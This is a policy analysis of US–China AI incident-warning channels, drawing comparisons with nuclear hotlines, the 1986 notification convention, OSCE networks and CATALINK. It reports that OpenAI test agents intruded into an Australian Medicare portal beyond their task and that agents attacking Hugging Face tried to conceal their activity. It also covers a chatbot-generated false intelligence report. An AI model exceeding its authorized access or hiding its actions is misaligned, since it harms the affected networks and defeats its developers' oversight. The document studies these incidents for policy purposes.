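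## Whether a crisis channel needs state control of the dangerous technology

Unlike a test message, a real warning about AI has to include facts about the AI. When Johnson wrote to Kosygin about the *Liberty* in 1967, he was describing the movements of his own navy. But the AI agents behind the best-known intrusions of 2026 belonged to a private company, OpenAI, which in one case took almost two months to notice what its agent had done.

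### What control of nuclear forces gave each government

A government that owns missiles and commands their crews usually hears quickly when something goes wrong, because its officers have a duty to report it. It can order the crews to stop, and it can explain their actions with some authority because it gave the orders.

All of this helped in the *Liberty* exchange. Vice Admiral Martin could recall his aircraft with a single order, and Johnson could explain their flight to Kosygin about two hours and twenty minutes after the Sixth Fleet first heard of the attack.

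State control was never complete, though. The *Liberty* never received its order to stay away from the coast, and Moscow could not direct the officers of B-59 in 1962.

Leaders also used the hotline to discuss armies they did not command. On 10 June 1967 Johnson passed on Israel's assurances that it had stopped advancing, though his advisers suspected that it hadn't. This is probably the closest precedent for a president passing on what an AI company has told him. Johnson could press Israel and ask its ambassador for the facts, but he risked losing credibility with Moscow if Israel's assurances were false.

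### Al-Sayed's objection

Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that governments can't simply copy the risk reduction centers of 1987. Al-Sayed notes that those centers carry notices about what states themselves do under arms control agreements. The body responsible for a missile launch also has, understands and sends the information about it.

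Frontier AI research takes place in private companies instead. American regulation is light, she writes, and the government only encourages companies to submit their models to it. It has little ability to test or monitor the models independently, and some of this year's intrusions became known only because the companies disclosed them. A center that depends on such a government might have nothing to send. She therefore calls the 1987 model "pointless" unless states also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

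She also worries that if governments handle incidents between themselves, a developer whose poor safety measures caused one may escape scrutiny.

Al-Sayed does see a need for some kind of channel, because AI agents might break into an adversary's critical infrastructure, or into systems that its conventional and nuclear forces share. The nuclear policy that the United States set out in 2022 suggests that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, so such an accident could be extremely dangerous. She also thinks that fixed-form notices would force governments to work out who does what, and that this might lead to broader rules.

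That last point counts against calling the center "pointless". If building a center makes officials ask who in their country would know about an incident, the center could come before the regulation and help bring it about. Her objection is still serious for the channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, because neither government has said how it would learn what its companies' systems had done.

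### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. It had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, and the agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

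Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June in American time to 10 September in Australian time. In a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. The timeline below uses Australian time and comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November.

| Date | Who learned what | Days since the breach |
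|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; nobody notices | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
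| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI could not report the intrusion for the first 54 days because it did not know about it. It found the intrusion only while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. According to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If the company's own assessment is correct, the longest delay has a technical remedy that doesn't require government control.

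OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. When Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, he said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

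The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. The agency then spent several days confirming the flaw and rated the incident low-impact. Nobody there had contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when someone from the minister's office suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised".

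Higher-level contact did not help either. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company's email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach then.

The Australians also worried about who would explain the incident first. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had begun publishing reports on other incidents, and asked whether it would publish this one. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company not to comment publicly unless both agreed. A badly timed announcement could do more harm between rivals. In 1973 Dobrynin heard about the American alert on the radio before Washington explained it to him, and Beijing might likewise learn from a company's website that an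 intrusion had occurred.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA, relaying Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack during a safety exercise and tried to conceal what they were doing.

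The victim therefore knew about the attack before the company responsible for it did. In 1967, by contrast, Israel's admission reached Washington less than two hours after the Sixth Fleet heard of the attack on the *Liberty*. Israeli commanders knew that their pilots and boat crews had attacked a ship, even though they had misidentified it.

If the victim in July had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington about the attack on 14 July. American officials might have asked every frontier developer in the country and received sincere denials. They could then have misled Beijing in good faith, much as Dobrynin seems to have misled Robert Kennedy about the missiles in 1962, and would have had to correct themselves a week later.

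A careful official would have said only that the government had not ordered the attack and was still looking for its source. That answer would have been true on the first day. It might not have satisfied Beijing, but it would have been safer than vouching for companies that didn't yet know what their agents had done.

### What reporting laws would have changed

Laws that make companies report incidents are the most direct answer to Al-Sayed, since they would give governments information without putting them in charge of AI development. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both require such reports. The European Union's AI Act includes a similar duty, and a voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents are not specific to AI.

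| Place | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent risks |
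| New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
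| China, since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of seriousness | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. Even under California's, the longest, a report would have been due two weeks before OpenAI's email.

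But most of these laws probably did not cover the breach. It killed and injured nobody, so California's main categories don't apply. Californian law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to that, since the agents tried to conceal their activity, but the law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity exercise counts as such a test.

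The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market, so it may not cover an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. This gap matters because both 2026 intrusions happened during internal testing.

China's rules mainly concern the operator of the affected network. If a foreign agent broke into a large Chinese network, the authorities should hear about it within hours. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report its own agent for breaking into a network abroad, and Beijing would need to know about such a break-in to warn Washington.

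The reports also might not reach the office that sends warnings. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and New York's reports go to a state financial regulator. The European reports go to EU and national authorities, which would not be part of a US–China channel. China has the most direct route, since provincial offices must pass the most serious cases to the national Cyberspace Administration within an hour. Someone there would still have to tell whichever office handles the channel, and neither government has named one.

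Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia will set up a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November, but Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a duty or set a date.

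Officials there are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to consult its lawyers before it reports anything, which would lengthen the kind of delay Kwon apologized for. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection will probably matter as much as the length of the deadline.

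A deadline measured in days may be too long anyway. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a weakness in software and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, a company could meet New York's deadline and still report too late for the victim to fix the weakness.

An Australian law could require OpenAI to report directly to the Australian government, because the company has staff and customers in Australia. Beijing has much less power over an American developer that does no business in China. If an American company caused an accident, the channel would therefore depend mainly on American law and the company's goodwill.

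### Private reactors and the 1986 convention

Governments have already promised to warn each other about accidents at privately run nuclear plants. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which covers accidents that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to it.

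The convention applies to a state's own facilities and those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". Jurisdiction alone is enough, so a government that does not own or run a reactor still owes its neighbors a warning if the operator is subject to its laws. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once and add further details as they become available. Kwon drew a similar lesson from the Medicare case, that a company should report before it has all the facts.

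Chernobyl is evidence that state control doesn't guarantee a warning. The Soviet state owned the plant, and Soviet leaders knew about the accident within hours. They announced it almost three days later, after instruments in Sweden had picked up the fallout.

The convention does not refute Al-Sayed, however, because governments regulate private reactors closely. Companies run most American reactors under federal licenses, and a company that declares an emergency must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. The United States can promise to warn its neighbors because it already requires these companies to report emergencies to the government. It has agreed to an AI channel without first securing such reports from AI companies.

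Radiation also makes an accident hard to hide. Sweden could measure the fallout and ask Moscow about it. The victim of an AI intrusion may notice nothing, as in Australia, or may know it was attacked but not by whom, as at Hugging Face. The recipient of a nuclear warning can check it with a detector, but the recipient of an AI warning would have to rely much more on the developer's own records.

Another limit is that the convention lets governments decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted to sign an AI agreement quickly could make a similar exception for military systems, but this would leave out the accidents that the two armed forces are most likely to mistake for an attack.

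### A false report inside the armed forces

The argument about private companies applies less well to an error that reportedly occurred inside the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN reported it on 18 September, relying on unnamed sources. Other outlets retold CNN's story, so they don't confirm it independently.

An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, officials discovered the mistake only when they examined the report more closely, shortly before the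 planned operation to board the ship.

BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* cites four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, but says only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board and aircraft already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional command answered its questions.

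Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. He thinks the technology industry is preoccupied with imaginary disasters while a real one nearly happened. His comparison is useful even to readers who take the other dangers more seriously. The analyst, the report and the boarding party all belonged to the state, but state control did not enable officials to see that the report was wrong.

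State control did allow them to call off the operation once they knew, without a company's agreement or a court order. It would also have let Washington explain a boarding to Beijing with full authority if the check had come too late.

The state may have had less control than it appears. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and quotes a former official who called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If the chatbot was a commercial product or a copy of one, the military may have depended on a company to explain why it had failed, even though it commanded the people who used it.

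American commanders could have used a channel to ask about the ship before the boarding. They probably would not have wanted to, since asking would have given a real smuggler time to get rid of the cargo. The surest safeguard was to check the intelligence before acting on it, which required no contact with China.

### Warning about an incident and stopping one

A government needs only timely knowledge to warn another country. Washington can tell Beijing that an OpenAI agent has entered a Chinese network without directing the company's research. It does need the company to notice the intrusion quickly and report it at once, and it needs someone at the receiving end who recognizes the report as urgent. All three were missing in the Medicare case. Al-Sayed is therefore right that dependable warnings require some regulation, but a duty to report is far less than state control.

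A channel would have some value even before such a duty existed. A government normally knows whether it has ordered an attack, and it can say so before anyone has identified the agents. OpenAI could apologize to Australia for what its agent had done, but only Washington could have assured Beijing that no American agency was behind an intrusion. That assurance would still be weak until the company supplied details that the victim could check.

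To vouch for a developer's account and avoid Johnson's position on 10 June 1967, an American official would need the right to inspect the company's records and would need staff who can understand them. Governments already have the power to inspect banks and reactors that they do not run.

State control matters most for stopping an incident that is still going on. The developer can usually shut down its own agents, and the victim can sometimes disconnect the system under attack, as Services Australia did with its portal. If the developer is slow or refuses, a government that has promised to stop the agents needs the legal power to order a shutdown. It needs that power in advance, because officials would hardly have time to seek it in court while a hospital's computers were failing. Both the developer and its government may be unable to shut down an *open-weight model*, because anyone with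 the hardware can run its published parameters.

A government also needs control of the technology to promise that an incident will not happen again. OpenAI told the Australians that it had paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models, and would resume when it was confident of its safeguards. The company made that decision and can reverse it. Washington could tell another government about the pause, but could not promise that it would last without the power to extend it.

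## Whether a crisis channel needs exactly two states

A government that knows exactly what its companies' AI agents have done still needs someone in the other capital to take its message. Washington and Beijing have had a direct line since 1998, but in several crises Chinese officials have refused American calls or kept the callers waiting. The new AI incident channel connects only these two governments, leaving out every other country that an agent might reach.

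### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In April 1998 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. Unlike the Moscow hotline, it carried voice. Negotiations had begun after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

The US and Chinese militaries took another ten years to get a line of their own. Patterson reports in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that on 29 February 2008, after years of talks, the Pentagon announced an agreement on a defense telephone link. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a recent promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008).

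The US Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) allows far more time than the leaders had in 1967, when Johnson answered Kosygin's first message within the hour. A side that wants to talk should normally give 48 hours' notice and state in writing who will speak, to whom and why. The other side should reply within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice, and either side can offer a substitute if the right official is unavailable. But the text doesn't shorten the 24 hours for a reply, the arrangement is voluntary, and the other side may decline to talk.

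Freeman and McFarland describe the cases in the table.

| Year | Event | What the Americans tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin, the Chinese leader | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry took 12 hours to answer |
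| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | US sailors asked for it back by radio | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, used the defense link | His counterpart took the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach their counterparts | They could not get through |
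| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | Austin requested a call | China declined |

In 2001 President George W. Bush also tried 12 times to reach Jiang, according to a recollection in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The two countries' presidents had already had a secure link for three years, so the difficulty was not due to the lack of one.

The Pentagon requested a call immediately after American jets shot down the balloon on Saturday 4 February 2023, and CNN (2023) reported the following Tuesday that China had declined. The Chinese defense ministry confirmed that it had received the request and turned it down, which the 2015 rules allow, although some accounts describe a phone ringing unanswered. Equipment was therefore not the problem in this case either.

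This record may look worse than it was, because American officials have good reason to publicize a refusal and much less reason to announce a call that went well. Still, only one of the six cases in the table is a clear success, and unofficial contacts had helped that call succeed by telling the Pentagon what the Chinese were worried about.

### China's reasons

China publicly explained its 2023 refusal. Tan Kefei, a defense ministry spokesman, said that the Americans had used force against a civilian airship and so "did not create the due atmosphere" for talks (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). The Pentagon answered that open lines are part of managing the relationship responsibly.

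China and the United States disagree about what a hotline is for. According to Chinascope, Teng Jianqun of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said in 2008, of a new line between the Chinese and Russian defense ministries, that everything, including the hotline, rested on "mutual trust". The Americans want a line to Beijing because they expect to need it most when neither side trusts the other.

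Most of the other explanations come from scholars, so they are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think. The best known compares hotlines to seatbelts for speeding drivers, because American commanders may fly and sail closer to China if they know they can telephone after an accident. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines could "embolden" such operations. The fear is reasonable, but American patrols near China continued during the years when Beijing refused calls, so the refusals don't seem to have discouraged them much.

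Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes more bluntly that China refuses and delays calls in order to show resolve and exert pressure. Hu Bo of Peking University points to the imbalance in military power. Washington and Moscow were roughly equal and equally afraid of each other, whereas China is weaker than the United States and has less freedom to be open.

The Chinese system also makes quick answers difficult. Freeman and McFarland write that officials below the top can't speak for the government until its leaders agree on a position, which may take days, and that an official who talks to foreigners without permission risks being accused of foreign influence. The defense minister may have little authority anyway. According to the Jamestown Foundation, in 2024 he did not belong to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

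The Jamestown Foundation concludes that when Beijing ignores a call, it sees no immediate danger of escalation. The cases of 2020 and 2023 fit this, since China took the call when it thought an attack might be coming. But an American official would be unwise to rely on this inference in a crisis because, if Wang is right, silence can also be a way of applying pressure, and the caller can't tell which of the two it means.

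China does answer some lines promptly. At least six run across its border with India, and the brigade and battalion commanders at each end can talk as soon as an incident occurs. The Jamestown Foundation calls this the only Chinese military hotline that works without a 48-hour wait. The commanders discuss a narrow subject and presumably have standing permission to do so. But a narrow subject isn't always enough. When relations with the Philippines were bad, China left Philippine calls unanswered on a line meant for incidents at sea.

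Some of these objections apply less to AI. A warning about an escaped agent doesn't help American ships sail closer to China. But a Chinese official could still make the seatbelt argument, that the channel lets American companies be careless and apologise afterwards.

The cases also suggest that the AI channel should carry text, because a written message arrives even when the other side won't take a call. In February 2023 Beijing could have read an American explanation and still refused to discuss it. Freeman and McFarland take up Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text line on which a junior official can confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. That would suit a system in which junior officials can't speak for their leaders.

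### A line that Moscow answered

In early March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, US European Command and the Russian defense ministry opened a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that when the Americans tested it, the Russians "did pick up the other end" (The Moscow Times, 2022).

The Americans went on testing the line twice a day, with a Russian speaker in Wiesbaden, Germany, making the calls, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*, published that November. By then the Americans had used it for one real message, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. The official who disclosed this would not say which operations. Another official had said when the line opened that it was not for complaints about Russian conduct in Ukraine, but its only reported use was close to such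 a complaint.

One call in nine months is too little to show that the line prevented anything, but it does show that a government can keep answering a rival when relations are at their worst in decades. The two armed forces were operating close to each other, which gave them a practical reason to stay in touch. They also used staff officers, so neither government had to decide whether a conversation between ministers would look like a concession.

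A line between two governments is much less useful when the weapon belongs to a third. On 15 November 2022, a missile landed in Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people, but neither Washington nor Moscow used the hotline. NATO thought it was probably a Ukrainian air-defense missile. Moscow could therefore have said only that the missile was not Russian, and few people in Warsaw would have believed this even though it was probably true.

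Two states are enough for a crisis channel only if both want to use it, and adding more states would not by itself make Beijing answer a call.

### Fifty-seven states on one network

The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) runs a shared communications network. The Netherlands set it up in 1992, and it now has about 150 stations in almost all the capitals of the 57 member states, which do not include China, according to the OSCE's *Communications Network*. Each station encrypts its messages and sends them over the internet through servers in Vienna, which avoids the 1,596 separate links needed to connect every pair of members.

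Members therefore have to trust the office in Vienna that runs the servers, but they need little trust in each other because most messages are notices that several treaties and agreements already require. The OSCE's *Decision No. 5/99* (1999) directs each state to monitor the network around the clock and to name a contact point that can send and receive messages.

The OSCE handles translation mostly through standard forms, which exist in all six of its working languages. A Spanish official can read a Russian notice because each item is in the same place on the Russian and Spanish forms. Senders write anything else in whichever working language they choose and add a translation where the reader needs one quickly. On the hotline, the receiving side did all the translating.

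The network can't verify that a message is true, so members have to check the contents themselves, by satellite or through the inspections that some of the agreements allow. But under the rules every message counts as an official communication of the state that sent it, which means a government can't easily disown a false one later.

Ukraine used the network in a crisis on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, when it asked for details of the Russian troops near its border. It made the request under the Vienna Document, the OSCE's main agreement on military confidence-building, which lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered that there was no such activity and accused Ukraine of trying to distract attention from Ukraine's own military activity. Russia then refused to attend any meeting on the subject, as Interfax's *Russia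 refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting* confirmed.

Forty-four states attended the first consultation on 16 February. Two days later the OSCE's two regular decision-making bodies met, again without Russia. According to the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine told them that 126,500 to 150,000 troops were near its border and in Crimea. Canada pointed out that public satellite images contradicted Russia's claim to be sending soldiers home. Russia invaded on 24 February.

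The equipment and forms worked but did not stop the invasion. A private line between Kyiv and Moscow would have carried the same denial. The larger network let dozens of governments see, within days and on the record, a direct question and a refusal to answer it. War on the Rocks argues that it can serve as an early warning when a state departs from the behavior that confidence-building measures lead others to expect. That is right, but American officials had been warning of an invasion for weeks, so the refusal was probably not what persuaded anyone.

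The network has outlasted much of the cooperation behind it. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. Graef (2025) describes the OSCE as in an unprecedented crisis and its military measures as severely weakened. Miotto nevertheless argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside the region should draw on the Vienna Document to build confidence about military AI. Its forms and contact points would be worth copying, but its procedure for unusual activity failed in the case that mattered most, because the state with something to hide could stay away.

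### CATALINK, a network without members

CATALINK is a design for a crisis network that all nine nuclear-armed states could share. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, has been developing it since 2019 with Swiss and German support. The institute argues that a serious conflict today would probably involve more than two nuclear-armed states, while existing crisis lines each connect only two.

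A leader would type a message on a small device called the Puck. Another component, called the Broker, would choose a route, which could include a purpose-built radio network whose stations relay messages for one another. The system is meant to deliver a text within minutes even if war has destroyed ordinary communications.

The design deals with distrust by having states rely on each other as little as possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, the code is public and each state would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. The hotline's founders chose a commercial cipher machine for a similar reason. However, states would still have to own and maintain the radio network together.

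The sender could pick one recipient or several, and nobody else could read the message. Two leaders could message each other only after their governments had exchanged encryption keys in person. Connecting all nine states would take 36 such exchanges, some between governments that barely speak, such as India and Pakistan or North Korea and the United States.

The keys would make it hard for an outsider to forge a message, though a leader could still lie in a real one. Protection against forgery is more useful than it was in 1963, since AI can now produce a convincing imitation of a president's voice. The institute's description doesn't mention translation, so the recipients would presumably do it. That would be harder in a conversation among several leaders, because each would work from a different translation of the same text.

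No state has adopted CATALINK, so nobody has used it in a crisis. The project held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026, and in May the Institute for Security and Technology was still looking for state supporters (*The CATALINK Brief*, 2026). Seven years of work have answered many of the technical objections to a shared network, so the lack of members suggests that those objections were not the main obstacle.

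### An agent that crosses three countries

An AI incident could easily involve more governments than the two on the US–China channel. Suppose an agent from an American developer runs on rented servers in Germany and breaks into a hospital's network in India. The hospital sees an attack from a German address. The German company knows who rented the servers but may not know what the customer was running. The developer has the agent's records but may not have read them. The American, German and Indian governments can each get part of the explanation, but the US–China channel doesn't connect any of them to each other.

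If the hospital were in China, the channel would connect two of the three states. Beijing's first evidence would still point to Germany, and German investigators might have to name the customer before Washington knew which company to ask. A Chinese official who distrusted both governments could also suspect that an American agency had used German servers to hide an attack.

It is unclear which government should send the warning here, because the United States has jurisdiction over the developer and Germany over the servers. The 1986 nuclear accident convention largely avoids this problem because a reactor is in one place. Under the simplest rule, the first government to learn of the intrusion would warn the victim's government, and the others would add what they know.

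The two states on a channel can pass some warnings on to other countries. In June 1967 Kosygin forwarded Johnson's message about the *Liberty* to Egypt within the hour. Washington could do the same for its allies, and it already has good communication links with countries such as Australia, whose health portal an OpenAI agent entered this June. Countries without close ties to either capital would have to rely on someone thinking to warn them.

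Open-weight models are an even harder case. If someone's copy breaks into a power company, the original developer can't switch it off and has no record of what it did. Almost every government, including the developer's, can truthfully say that it did not order the attack.

The developer could still explain how the model tends to behave and how a network operator might recognize it. Every country would find that useful, because a copy could be running anywhere, but a two-member channel would deliver it to only one foreign government. But a description detailed enough to help defenders might also help attackers, and it is more likely to leak as more governments receive it.

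### Starting with two, and adding others

The best reason to start with the United States and China is that most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries, which Bessent called the first and second AI powers. Their governments could therefore require reports from most of the companies whose agents are likely to cause the worst accidents. An arrangement would need both countries to cover the most capable systems.

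The United States and China are the two governments most likely to mistake an accident for an attack by the other. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report of September 2026, describes proposals from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He wants a military hotline on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

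That message has to go from one government to the other, and a third government would add little to it. The message may also come too late, since the experts in the report think leaders might have only minutes to decide. Sisson and Jiang therefore propose limits on attacks as well as a direct line. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang wants to ban autonomous attacks on those systems.

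Two governments can also agree faster than a larger group. The hotline became possible in 1963 partly because the negotiators dropped the United Nations secretary-general and the other capitals from the plan. Miller lists about eighteen later hotline arrangements, almost all of them between two governments. The only one with an alliance at one end is the 2003 line between Russia and NATO. Secrecy is also easier with two, because a government that hesitates to tell one rival about a weakness in its best models is even less likely to tell 56 other states.

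The main argument for a wider network is that the servers and victims in an AI crisis could be in any country, and copies of open-weight models are already spread around the world. A wider network would also help if Beijing refused an American call, one of the failures described above, because another member could pass on the message or at least see that Washington had tried to send it. And systems as capable as today's best may not stay concentrated in two countries, because developers elsewhere could match them even if they never lead.

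A wider network could build on existing efforts rather than begin with a new treaty or new machines. The OSCE's members already send each other cyber notices, and talks at the United Nations have worked on a way for every government to make urgent contact about cyber incidents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The United Nations arrangement is more promising for AI because it could include China.

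The case for starting with two states is stronger for messages in which one government assures another that it has not attacked, because these depend on that government's word and may contain secrets. For technical warnings, such as the addresses an agent is using or the signs that a particular open-weight model is in use, there is a stronger case for a wider network. Washington and Beijing could use one form for both kinds of message and put the technical details in a separate part that either could forward to other countries on its own.

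The United States and China would first need words that other countries could use. The OSCE faced this problem with cyber incidents, and asked each member to send the others a list of its terms with definitions, as a first step toward a common glossary. The two countries could exchange such lists now, beginning with "SI" and "AI".
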